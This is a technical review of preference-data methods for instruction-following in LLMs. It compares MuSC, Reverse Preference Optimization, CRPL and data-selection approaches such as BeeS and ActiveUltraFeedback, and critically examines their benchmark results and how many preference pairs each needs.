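The procedure has three aims, which Huang and colleagues call negativity, consistency and contrastiveness. Negativity means the rejected response fails to follow the full instruction. Consistency means the rejected response is something the model might write, since making a response less likely has little effect if the model would almost never have produced it. Contrastiveness means the chosen and rejected responses are fairly similar, so that the broken constraints account for much of the difference between them.

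These aims can conflict. Removing five of the seven constraints would almost guarantee a failure, but the two notices might then have little in common.

Apart from the filter for identical answers, nothing checks whether a pair meets the aims. The model may avoid exclamation marks without being told to, and it may ignore the word limit even when the instruction includes it. Before training, the UltraChat model met 54% of constraints on CFBench. If it met a constraint 54% of the time when the instruction included it, and 30% of the time by chance when the instruction didn't, only the chosen response would meet a given dropped constraint in 38% of pairs. Only the rejected response would meet it in 14%, and both or neither would meet it in the other 48%.

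These noisy pairs can still be useful because, in this example, chosen responses meet the dropped constraint 1.8 times as often as rejected ones. Constraints kept in both versions create no such difference, so training should have little effect on how often the model meets them.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test for LLM judges, has a much stricter standard for pairs. It keeps a pair only if the better response is at least as good on every constraint. Annotators then remove ambiguous cases, such as pairs where both responses break a constraint to different degrees, or where the responses differ greatly in style or writing quality.

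One of the two pairs that Huang and colleagues print would probably fail that review, because the two responses are not similar enough and the chosen one is wrong. The instruction asks for a sentence to be rewritten as C# code. The chosen response is a short program that, as printed, lacks a closing quotation mark and would not compile. The rejected response is a line of ordinary English, so the pair does favour code over prose.

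### Training the two SFT-only models

Huang and colleagues trained each SFT-only model for two passes over the pairs made from their 2,000 WizardLM instructions. With 64 pairs per update, that comes to about 62 updates if every instruction yields a pair. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ and $\beta$ was 0.2.

The loss also includes the ordinary SFT loss with a weight of 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

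The SFT loss helps keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, which DPO alone can allow. Its strength depends on whether it is summed or averaged over tokens, which Huang and colleagues do not specify. At the start of training, leaving aside MuSC's token weights, the DPO gradient pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a coefficient of $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. If the SFT loss is summed, it doubles that push, and ordinary imitation of the model's own answers would be a substantial part of the training. If it is averaged over a 200-token response, it adds only 0.5%.

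### Three rival methods

The experiment compares MuSC with three other methods that learn from a model's own output.

Self-Reward builds preference pairs from a model's scores of its own responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, sampled four responses to each prompt and had the same model score each one out of five. They averaged three scores per response, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and discarded ties. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the updated model generated and scored the next set of responses. The win rate of their 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% before the first round to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after a second.

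Huang and colleagues used a variant that divides the judgement into separate parts, which should suit instructions with many constraints. They argue that with Self-Reward, a model still judges its own answers to complex instructions poorly, and its answers to the same instruction tend to be alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) supports the second point. Over successive rounds, the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses became more alike. When the responses are nearly the same, the upward and downward parts of the DPO gradient almost cancel, and learning stalls. The paper proposes taking the rejected responses from the initial model.

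The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Self-Reward. Yuan and colleagues first trained their much larger model on 1,630 examples of judging, and found that such examples help. Huang and colleagues describe no similar preparation for their 8-billion-parameter models.

Self-Correct comes from a method for improving answers without training. In *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) have a model write a response and list the instruction's constraints. A critic model then identifies the constraints the response breaks, and the first model revises the response. The last two steps repeat until the critic finds no errors or the process reaches a set limit. Huang and colleagues turned this into training data by pairing the first response with the corrected one.

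The method's gains depend heavily on the quality of the critic's feedback. With weak feedback and no outside data, the method improved Mistral 7B's instruction-level score by a relative 4.8% on a set of real user requests and 1.2% on IFEval. Stronger feedback raised those gains to 22.0% and 33.8%. Ferraz and colleagues found that open models such as Mistral were much worse than proprietary ones at checking constraints.

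I-SHEEP uses no rejected responses. In the original version (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a pretrained model writes instructions and answers, scores the results, discards those below a threshold and trains on the rest with SFT. The new model then produces data for another round. In the SFT-only experiment, the instructions came from WizardLM, as they did for the other methods.

### Results on the SFT-only models

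MuSC scored highest on all four benchmarks for both models. The table shows the constraint and instruction rates for CFBench, the hard satisfaction rate for FollowBench, and the length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval 2, with the average answer length in characters beside it.

| Model and method | CFBench constraints met | CFBench all met | FollowBench | ComplexBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
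| **UltraChat model** | 0.54 | 0.18 | 33.64 | 44.89 | 5.94 | 861 |
| Self-Reward | 0.58 | 0.20 | 39.24 | 53.69 | 9.64 | 1,099 |
| Self-Correct | 0.32 | 0.08 | 18.59 | 36.38 | 3.47 | 575 |
| I-SHEEP | 0.57 | 0.19 | 42.22 | 52.95 | 10.35 | 1,283 |
| MuSC | 0.66 | 0.25 | 48.93 | 56.24 | 11.13 | 1,112 |
| **Tulu model** | 0.56 | 0.20 | 36.26 | 54.52 | 6.00 | 992 |
| Self-Reward | 0.60 | 0.22 | 41.71 | 55.84 | 9.71 | 1,307 |
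| Self-Correct | 0.31 | 0.08 | 24.67 | 40.44 | 3.21 | 623 |
| I-SHEEP | 0.61 | 0.22 | 43.16 | 58.20 | 10.77 | 1,402 |
| MuSC | 0.70 | 0.28 | 51.26 | 62.98 | 13.20 | 1,341 |

The gains over the starting models are large for 62 updates. ComplexBench scores rose by 11 and 8 points, and FollowBench scores rose by 15 points for both models. CFBench's priority rate, which isn't in the table, rose from 0.25 to 0.34 and from 0.27 to 0.40.

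I-SHEEP is the most useful comparison, because it trains on self-written answers without rejecting any. It achieved 85% of MuSC's gain in win rate for the UltraChat model and 66% for the Tulu model, but only 25% and 36% of MuSC's gain in CFBench's constraint rate. This suggests that a model can get much of the improvement on everyday requests by training on its own better answers. MuSC's advantage is clearest on tests of constraints. For the UltraChat model, its lead over I-SHEEP in win rate is only 0.8 points, which could easily come from the choice of test questions. Longer answers don't explain MuSC's lead, since I-SHEEP's answers were even longer.

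Self-Correct lowered every score. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models could not correct their own answers to complex instructions. If a revision is worse than the first attempt, the pair trains the model to prefer the worse answer. One Self-Correct result is a misprint. The UltraChat model's priority rate is listed as 0.01, below its instruction rate of 0.08, which is impossible because a response that meets every constraint also passes the priority test.

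Because both models come from the same pretrained Llama 3 model, the experiment provides little evidence about other sizes or families. No people rated the answers to check GPT-4o's judgments. The experiment also didn't test MuSC without its token weights, which depend on the model's uncertainty, or without the added SFT term, so the gains can't be attributed to the preference pairs alone.

### Dropping, negating or substituting a constraint

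Huang and colleagues also tested two other ways to alter the instruction behind the rejected response. Negating a constraint replaces it with its opposite, so "under 80 words" becomes "over 80 words". Substituting a constraint replaces it with an unrelated one, such as a request to mention the weather. They ran these tests only on preference-trained models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

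| Change to the constraint | Llama 3, CFBench all met | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2, CFBench all met | Qwen2, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 21.07 | 0.36 | 15.53 |
| Drop | 0.34 | 23.43 | 0.43 | 19.31 |
| Negate | 0.28 | 18.94 | 0.37 | 17.82 |
| Substitute | 0.28 | 20.48 | 0.39 | 19.05 |

Dropping constraints did best throughout. Compared with no training, both alternatives lowered Llama 3's win rate but raised every other score in the table. Huang and colleagues write that the alternatives degraded performance, which holds for every score only in comparison with dropping.

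They attribute this to the altered instructions straying too far from the original. A model that follows "over 80 words" will certainly break the original limit, so negating the constraint should produce failures more reliably. But it may also produce a notice that the model would rarely write for the original request. If this explanation is right, keeping the altered instruction close to the original matters more than guaranteeing a failure.

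The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In the main results, with the same Llama model and source of instructions, MuSC's instruction rate on CFBench is 0.30, only 0.02 above the alternatives. All the scores in the "drop" row for Qwen2 match those in another row of the paper, for a version with different token weights, so the methods in this comparison may differ in more than how they change the constraint. The captions of the negation and substitution prompts also appear to be swapped, so it is uncertain which row belongs to which method.

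Huang and colleagues chose to drop 30% of the constraints. As the share rose from 10% to 50%, CFBench scores rose and then fell slightly, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell considerably. The researchers seem to have chosen 30% using these two benchmarks, which they also used for the main results, so those results may be slightly inflated. They did not repeat the test on SFT-only models, which handle constraints less well and might therefore need a different share.

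### Rewriting the instruction to fit the answer

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which changes the instruction after the model has answered. It addresses a problem with preferring whichever response meets more constraints. Suppose one notice is 95 words long, which is over the limit, but meets the other six constraints. A second keeps to the limit but has an exclamation mark and no signature, so it meets only five. Training then favours the notice that breaks the word limit.

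Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO) reverses each constraint that the chosen response failed. "Under 80 words" becomes "at least 80 words", so the first notice now meets all seven constraints. The second notice now fails three, which widens the gap between them from one constraint to three. RPO also makes a second pair by choosing the second notice and reversing the constraints on exclamation marks and the signature.

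The loss adds a margin that depends on the number of constraints, $g$, on which the responses differ. With $x'$ for the rewritten instruction, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x',y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x',y_l)-\gamma g\big).$$

The main experiments use $\gamma=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$. For the notices, $g=3$ and the extra margin is 0.15, which corresponds to a gap of 1.5 between the log-ratios. A pair that differs on more constraints needs a wider gap before its gradient becomes small.

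MuSC's chosen responses may themselves break constraints, a weakness that RPO addresses. Perfect responses, which meet every constraint, are hard to find by sampling. Huang, Lin and colleagues drew five responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 5,000 queries. They found a perfect one for 59% of queries with fewer than five constraints, but for only 23% of those with five or more. When they made pairs directly from these samples, the chosen response was at least as good as the rejected one on every constraint in 63% of pairs. RPO's reversal makes any response perfect by definition, provided that the judge and the rewriting are accurate.

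RPO also trains the model on constraints and their opposites. In MuSC's pairs, the preferred response always follows the constraint as first written, so a model could partly succeed by learning that short notices are better in general. With RPO, a short notice is better under one instruction and worse under another, so the model has to use the instruction's wording.

The method requires a judgement on every constraint of every response, for which Huang, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. In a manual check of 500 reversed constraints, 85.2% were perfect, 4.0% had slight errors, 8.4% were unacceptable and 2.4% could not be reversed. In one failed reversal, "end with an exclamation mark" became "end with a period", so a reply that ended with a question mark would meet neither version. Some correct reversals are requests that few people would make, such as keeping a topic vague so that users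 don't understand the rating criteria.

Huang, Lin and colleagues took models that had already had preference training and trained them further on conversations of several turns. On SysBench, which tests whether a model follows standing instructions throughout a conversation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fully met 55.9% of instructions before this training, 66.7% after DPO and 71.3% after RPO. On Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to several turns, DPO left the average almost unchanged at 66.7, while RPO raised it to 69.2. Without the extra margin, RPO still kept about 60% of its advantage over DPO on both tests, so most of the benefit seems to come from the reversed constraints.

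### Checking the pairs with code

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* keeps MuSC's idea of changing a constraint, but controls how the change affects the set of acceptable answers. If the original limit is under 80 words, "under 120 words" accepts every answer the original does, and more. "Between 60 and 120 words" accepts some of the same answers, and "over 100 words" accepts none of them. The researchers call these relationships containment, partial overlap and disjointness. They classify MuSC as covering only the disjoint case, but this seems wrong, since any notice that meets all seven constraints also meets the five that remain after two are dropped.

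The method, CRPL, then checks that each response falls in the intended set. A stronger model, DeepSeek v3.1, writes a short program for every constraint and rewrites any program that fails more than one of six test cases. The check prevents a common fault in MuSC's pairs, where the rejected response meets the dropped constraint by chance. On 108 responses to IFEval prompts, the programs matched the official verdict 93 times, compared with 75 for an LLM judge. A model trained on pairs checked by the programs met every constraint in 85.4% of prompts, compared with 80.8% for one trained on pairs checked by the judge.

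In the main experiment, CRPL raised the preference-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 71.2% to 90.7% on held-out IFEval prompts. Leaving out the disjoint pairs reduced the result to 82.9%, the largest drop for any of the relationships. Leaving out any other type gave 84.3% to 85.9%, but the gap between 82.9% and 85.9% is only about three of the 108 test prompts. The larger drop for disjoint pairs need not contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that negation is worse than dropping, because they compared single methods, while this experiment removed one part of a mixture.

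CRPL also relies much more on an outside model than MuSC does. Its main version used 12,000 pairs, with responses from DeepSeek. In another version, which used repeated rounds of DPO, the Qwen model wrote the responses itself, but DeepSeek still supplied the altered instructions and the programs. Qwen's IFEval score rose only to 76.9% in that version.

*STAIF* (2026) trains models in two stages. The first uses preferences for subjective constraints that code can't check, such as whether an apology sounds sincere. The second uses reinforcement learning with automatic checks for objective constraints, such as a word limit. Its stated reason is that existing preference methods provide too little signal on objective constraints. For example, a notice of 79 words and one of 84 can share almost all their text, so DPO can learn little from the pair about a limit between the two, whereas a program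 can count the words and reward the model directly.

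## How many preference pairs are needed

Huang and colleagues' success with 2,000 pairs doesn't show whether 500 would have been enough or 20,000 would have been better. Other researchers have trained the same model on different numbers of pairs, but their headline figures are hard to compare because some label a large dataset and train on a small part of it, while others label a small part and have the model label the rest.

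### Training on a tenth of a dataset

UltraFeedback is a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs on a wide range of prompts. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained an SFT-only Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, labelled "Base" in their tables, on the full dataset and on subsets of 6,000 pairs. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.61% before preference training, 12.33% after training on 6,000 random pairs, and 17.32% after training on the full dataset. It was highest, at 19.53%, after training on 6,000 pairs picked by their selection method, BeeS.

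BeeS calculates two reward margins for every pair. The external margin is the difference between the scores a separate reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses. The implicit margin is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios under a 3-billion-parameter model that Deng and colleagues trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The two margins correlated only weakly, so a pair that looks correctly labelled by one can look mislabelled by the other.

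BeeS converts each margin $m_i$ to a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1. It then combines the two numbers as if they were independent probabilities that the label is right:

$$p_i=\frac{\min(\max(m_i,L),U)-L}{U-L},\qquad P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

The lower limit $L$ is −2, and Deng and colleagues set the upper limit $U$ so that only a few outlying pairs exceed it. Suppose $U$ is 8 for both margins. Two margins of 6 then give $p_1=p_2=0.8$ and a combined value of 0.94. Margins of 6 and −1 give 0.31, and margins of 6 and −2 give zero. Two margins of zero give 0.06, whereas a true probability would be about 0.5. $P$ is therefore best read as a ranking score that favours pairs with large margins on both measures.

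The 7-point advantage over random pairs is too large to come from the choice of test questions. The 2.2-point lead over the full dataset is less certain, because the researchers ran each experiment once and a single score in this range has a margin of error of up to 2.7 points. But BeeS also beat the full dataset, by 21.67 to 19.92, on a version of UltraFeedback with responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 6,000 selected pairs also did better than the full dataset when the models were trained with IPO and two other methods related to DPO.

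A further experiment trained an SFT-only Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on only 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets, or 2% to 3% of each. The datasets were TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, HH, which contains dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, with GPT-4 as the judge. Scores in the UltraFeedback column are higher than they would be on AlpacaEval 2 because they come from the original AlpacaEval, which uses a much weaker opponent.

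| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| 2,000 with the largest external margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| 2,000 with the largest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| 2,000 selected by BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

On TL;DR, training on the full dataset of about 93,000 pairs gave worse results than training on 2,000 random pairs, so extra pairs can hurt performance. Each margin on its own also did worse than random selection on one dataset. The practical argument for combining the margins is that someone with a new dataset wouldn't know in advance which one to trust.

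BeeS offers two of the four kinds of data efficiency, since it uses fewer training pairs and less computation in the final run. Training on the full dataset took about nine hours on four GPUs. BeeS does not reduce the number of labels needed, because selection starts from a fully labelled pool. The external margin also depends on a reward model trained on other preference data.

The saving shrinks further when the model has to write the responses. In another test, the 8-billion-parameter SFT-only model went through three rounds of DPO on its own responses. In each round it answered 20,000 prompts five times, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt. Keeping 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs per round raised the final win rate from 29.03 to 32.31. But writing and scoring the responses still took about 3.5 hours per round. If training time is proportional to the number of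 pairs, selection cut each round by about a third, from about 6.4 hours to 4.2.

### Choosing which responses to label

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) chooses response pairs before labelling them. It starts from the SFT-only version of Tulu 3 8B. For each prompt, 30 open models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters each write a response. A reward model with 20 small output networks then gives every response 20 scores. Their average is the predicted reward, and their spread gives an upper and a lower bound. A selection rule picks two of the responses, and an LLM judge decides which is better. The reward model trains on these decisions after each batch of 64 prompts.

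The researchers propose two selection rules:

- **Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS)** draws a random value between the bounds for each response and takes the response with the highest value. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest.
- **DeltaUCB** takes the two responses with the largest possible gap, measured from the upper bound of one to the lower bound of the other.

Suppose the bounds are 2 and 3 for response A, 0 and 4 for B, and −2 and −1 for C. DeltaUCB pairs B with C because their largest possible gap is 6, compared with 5 for A and C. DRTS always picks C as the weaker response, and picks A as the stronger one about five times in eight and B otherwise. Both rules favour large differences in quality, following the Delta Learning Hypothesis that the difference between two responses matters more than how good either one is.

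The Tulu model had a higher average score when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either rule than on 60,000 pairs from random selection or from UltraFeedback's standard rule. The standard rule pairs the best of four random responses, as scored by a judge, with one of the other three. The average covers four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval, TruthfulQA (resistance to common misconceptions) and AlpacaEval 2. The next table shows the gains in points on each benchmark when training used all the prompts.

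| Selection rule | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 75.8 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 8.3 |
| Random | +2.4 | +2.8 | +5.6 | +7.7 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | +3.7 | −0.1 | +3.9 | +7.2 |
| DRTS | +5.5 | +5.0 | +14.3 | +25.9 |
| DeltaUCB | +4.0 | +2.5 | +13.7 | +28.1 |
| DRTS, average of five runs | +5.7 | +2.5 | +13.2 | +24.6 |
| DeltaUCB, average of five runs | +5.8 | +1.7 | +10.3 | +23.0 |

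AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than half of the total gain for both rules, and IFEval accounts for 10% or less. DRTS gained 5.0 points on IFEval in the main experiment but averaged 2.5 over five runs, no better than the single run with random pairs. The evidence that careful selection can replace a large dataset therefore concerns answer quality and truthfulness. On IFEval, which checks constraints with code, the selected pairs show no clear advantage over random ones.

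The method needs fewer labels and training pairs but more computation to generate responses. Over the full prompt set, generating the responses took about 600 GPU-hours, judging them another 600, and the selection loop 32. Judging took so long because the researchers scored all 30 responses to every prompt in advance, so that they could compare many rules. In ordinary use, the judge would see only two responses per prompt, but all 30 models would still have to respond to every prompt. For 10,000 prompts, that means 300,000 responses, or about 100 GPU-hours at the same rate.

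A pool of the five largest and five smallest models did almost as well as all 30, while the 15 largest alone did much worse. The selection also depends on earlier preference data, because the reward model that guides it is built on an existing reward model.

The number of pairs needed also depends on how they are used. Training a separate reward model took about 40,000 of the selected pairs to match the results from UltraFeedback's original dataset, at least four times as many as DPO needed to exceed them. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, random pairs worked much better than with DPO, but only in large numbers.

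### Few labels, many pairs

*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used 2,000 labelled pairs for initial training and then had the model label its own pairs. Its main starting model was Mistral 7B, trained only with SFT on UltraChat. After DPO on the 2,000 pairs, the model generated two responses to each new prompt. The response with the higher implicit reward, measured against the original SFT model, was labelled as preferred. Three rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts.

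To limit the effect of self-labelling mistakes, the loss treats the 10% of labels that look least certain as 90% likely to be right. The researchers find these labels by extrapolating from the reference model through the current one to approximate a more strongly trained model. This refinement raised the length-controlled win rate after three rounds only slightly, from 14.41% to 15.39%. The SFT model scored 7.58%, and DPO on the 2,000 labelled pairs alone scored 9.03%. Zephyr-7B-β, which was built from the same pretrained model and SFT dataset but trained on all of UltraFeedback's labels, scored 11.75%.

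Kim and colleagues also varied the number of labels. This table gives length-controlled win rates after DPO on the labelled pairs alone and after two rounds of self-labelling.

| Labelled pairs | About 500 | About 1,000 | 2,000 | About 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on these pairs | 7.85 | 7.68 | 9.03 | 11.37 |
| After two self-labelled rounds | 10.36 | 12.36 | 16.23 | 18.52 |

On their own, 500 or 1,000 pairs had almost no effect. If the researchers kept their usual settings, however, the model received only about 45 updates with 500 pairs, compared with nearly 190 with 2,000. Huang and colleagues obtained their gains with about 62 updates at twice the learning rate, so the poor results with small samples may be partly due to too little training.

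The method reduces only the number of labelled pairs needed. By the end of the third round, the model had trained on about 60,000 pairs, as many as in the full dataset. The last 30,000 pairs may not have helped, since the length-controlled win rate fell from 16.23 after two rounds to 15.39 after three. That drop is smaller than the variation between initial samples. With three different sets of 2,000 labelled pairs, the win rate after two rounds was 16.23, 13.77 and 16.38.

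Kim and colleagues call the initial labels human-annotated, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, as Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data is the Algorithm*. The experiment shows that a model can make good use of a few labels from a stronger model, but it doesn't directly test a few labels from people, which might be more or less consistent than GPT-4's.

Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that had also gone through SFT on UltraChat, rose from 5.88 to 7.02 with DPO on the labelled pairs and to 9.10 with the full method. The same table has Llama 3 and Phi-3 models in a row marked "SFT", but these are released "Instruct" models, so their results provide no further evidence about SFT-only models.

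### Opposite selection rules and larger datasets

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) also trained on 10% of a dataset, but chose pairs with small implicit margins. They started from the same SFT-only Tulu 3 model as Melikidze and colleagues, and measured the margins using the SFT and DPO versions of a different Llama 3 model. On four datasets, the selected pairs gave length-controlled win rates of 17.92 to 20.56, compared with 17.84 to 18.74 for the full datasets. The selected pairs beat a random 10% by only 0.9 to 1.3 points, well within the uncertainty from 805 test questions.

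They argue that DPO's gradient factor shrinks as the margin grows, so the model should learn the most from pairs with a small margin. However, they calculated the margins with a different model, and the margins of the model being trained all start at zero. A small margin in another model might predict which pairs will stay difficult, but the gradient argument alone doesn't establish that.

The results also conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, who got slightly worse results from pairs with implicit margins near zero than from random pairs on all three datasets. Pairs with the most negative margins gave far worse results, scoring 37.02 on UltraFeedback against 82.86 for random pairs. Qi and colleagues rank pairs from the lowest margin upwards, including negative ones, so their subset starts with the kind of pair that gave the worst results in the other study. The different selecting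 models may explain the conflict, since one had extensive DPO training and the other had seen 2,000 pairs. Choosing pairs by implicit margin remains a risky way to save data because no experiment here isolates the effect of the selecting model.

Like BeeS, this method trains on fewer pairs but needs a labelled pool. It also needs a model that has already had preference training. Each pair in the pool requires four calculations, one for each response under each of two models.

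Djuhera and colleagues achieved a smaller percentage reduction, but on a much larger dataset. They combined five public datasets into UltraMix, which has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five. They tested it on eight SFT-only models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and every model had its highest average score over 14 benchmarks when trained on UltraMix. For the Llama 3.1 model, the average rose from 50.09 after SFT to 53.96 with TuluDPO and 56.04 with UltraMix.

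In one step of building UltraMix, adding only 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning to a 187,000-pair version raised the average score of each of the eight models by 0.2 to 0.7 points. A gain that small would mean little on one model, but it is more convincing because all eight improved.

Results for Huang, Lin and colleagues' Reverse Preference Optimization, which rewrites constraints to fit an answer, stayed roughly flat as the number of preference pairs grew from 5,000 to 20,000. But their starting models had already had preference training, so an SFT-only model might keep improving beyond 5,000 pairs.

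### When DPO adds almost nothing

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tried DPO on GPT-2, an early model with only 124 million parameters. One task was to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines. Shakespeare's own continuation was the chosen response, and one sampled from the model was the rejected response. The researchers built three sets of pairs:

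- 97 pairs from the same sonnets that they had used for SFT.
- 65 pairs from sonnets that they had kept out of SFT.
- 325 pairs from those same 65 sonnets, with five rejected continuations for each.

They conclude that DPO brought only small, task-dependent gains over good SFT. The set of 325 pairs has no prompts or chosen responses that aren't already in the set of 65, so it adds much less information than its size suggests. The set of 97 reuses chosen text that the model had already learned to imitate.

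The other task suggests that a shortage of pairs isn't the only reason for the small gains. Feng and Yang had 283,011 examples for training the model to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. In each preference pair, the correct label was chosen and the wrong one rejected. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, and DPO afterwards raised it to 90.05%, in a single run of each. Because there were only two possible labels, SFT already made the wrong one less likely by making the right one more likely. The pairs therefore repeated what SFT had taught, and adding more would not have changed that.

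The study's version of the loss also leaves out the reference model, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the results don't rule out gains from 65 or 325 pairs in a larger model. The study does show that a preference pair has to contain something the SFT data lacked.

### Redundant pairs

If most pairs in a dataset are redundant, training on a small random sample should work nearly as well as training on the full dataset. Comparing random subsets with full datasets tests this. The last column in this table is the share of the full dataset's gain in length-controlled win rate that the random subset achieved.

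| Study and dataset | Random pairs | Before | Random subset | Full dataset | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 6,000 | 9.61 | 12.33 | 17.32 | 35% |
| Deng and colleagues, UltraFeedback with Llama responses | 6,000 | 9.61 | 11.58 | 19.92 | 19% |
| Qi and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 6,100 | 2.57 | 17.53 | 18.44 | 94% |
| Qi and colleagues, Skywork | 7,700 | 2.57 | 19.60 | 18.13 | 109% |
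| Qi and colleagues, RLHFlow | 10,000 | 2.57 | 18.57 | 18.74 | 99% |
| Qi and colleagues, SHP | 38,500 | 2.57 | 16.58 | 17.84 | 92% |

Qi and colleagues' results strongly support the idea that many preference pairs are redundant, while Deng and colleagues' results do not. Both used UltraFeedback, so the difference can't be due only to the data. The starting scores are hard to reconcile, as Melikidze and colleagues measured 8.3 for the same Tulu model that scores 2.57 here. Qi and colleagues write that they compared each model with the one trained on the full dataset, but they can't have obtained these scores that way, because the full-dataset model would then score about 50 against itself.

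The amount of training may explain some of the disagreement. Deng and colleagues made two passes through each set of pairs, so a run on 6,000 pairs had about a tenth as many updates as a run on the full dataset. A random subset can perform worse because the model has barely changed, even if the missing pairs contain nothing new. On this view, BeeS works partly because pairs with large margins are quick to learn. Deng and colleagues found that the loss fell fastest on the pairs it selected. Training on the random subset for more passes, until the number of updates matched the full run, would show how much of the gap comes from having fewer updates.

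Redundancy also can't explain why a selected subset would beat the full dataset. If the extra pairs only repeated information already in the subset, training on them would waste computation without lowering the score.

### Wrong labels

Incorrect labels could lower it. Djuhera and colleagues scored both responses in every pair with an independent reward model. In four of their five datasets, including UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, the reward model agreed with the label for only 70–80% of pairs.

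Deng and colleagues argue that labelling errors shrink the reward differences a model learns. Suppose one response is truly better by a margin of 2, so that an accurate rater would prefer it 88% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the observed preference falls to 73%, which corresponds to a margin of about 1, half the true value. Selecting pairs with large margins counteracts this because their labels are less likely to be wrong and their reward differences are larger than average.

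This explanation accounts for selected pairs beating a full dataset, but not for small random samples doing so, because random samples contain the same proportion of errors as the whole. On TL;DR, 2,000 random pairs beat the full dataset by almost 10 points, so something besides the error rate must have made training on the full dataset less effective. One possibility is longer training on the same mixture of good and bad labels.

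When Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix, cleaning the data raised average scores less than adding 20,000 pairs chosen largely by type of task. They first kept only pairs with well-written prompts and labels that agreed with the reward model, and removed duplicates and responses with low rewards. With the remaining 170,000 pairs, the Llama model's average score was 54.16, almost the same as the 53.96 from TuluDPO, and its IFEval score fell from 80.35 to 79.38. Adding the 20,000 pairs then raised the average to 56.04. For the Qwen 2.5 model, the filtering brought 0.9 points and the added pairs another 1.6.

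A reward model's disagreement with a label is also only limited evidence that the label is wrong. On HH, training on the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward-model margins gave slightly worse results than training on random pairs, so large margins didn't correspond to the qualities being tested. Some of the 20–30% of pairs where the reward model and the label disagree are probably close calls or matters of taste.

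### Abilities the model already has

A few thousand pairs could also be enough if the model can already write good answers and only needs to produce them more often. Spread Preference Annotation is the best test of this, because after the first 2,000 pairs every response came from the model itself. The length-controlled win rate still rose from 9.03 to 15.39, and this improvement had to come from responses the model could already produce. The same is true of the improvement from Huang and colleagues' 2,000 pairs.

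The Mistral model learned, in part, to write longer answers. Before training, its uncorrected win rate was 4.72, below its length-controlled rate of 7.58, which indicates that its answers were shorter than GPT-4's. After training, the uncorrected rate was 21.13, well above the length-controlled rate of 15.39, so its answers had probably become longer than GPT-4's. Answer length is easy to change with few examples, and length control removes only part of its effect on the win rate.

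The gains in Melikidze and colleagues' study also fit this explanation. Scores rose most on open-ended answers, where a change of style can win many comparisons, and much less on school mathematics, where the model has to calculate the right answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the Tulu model already scored 75.8 on mathematics and had less room to improve. The responses in the preference pairs also came from 30 other models, some far stronger, so the model could have learned new content from them as well.

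In Feng and Yang's paraphrase task, by contrast, a small model has to learn the skill from its training data. With SFT alone, GPT-2's accuracy was 78.7% with 2,830 examples, 83.9% with 28,300 and 88.7% with 283,000. Repeating the smaller set did not make up for its size. In about 15 minutes of training, two passes through all the examples gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86.2, compared with 82.3 for ten passes through a tenth of them. This was supervised training on one narrow task, so the numbers don't apply to DPO, but they suggest that a few thousand pairs will help most when the SFT model already gives the desired kind of answer some of the time.

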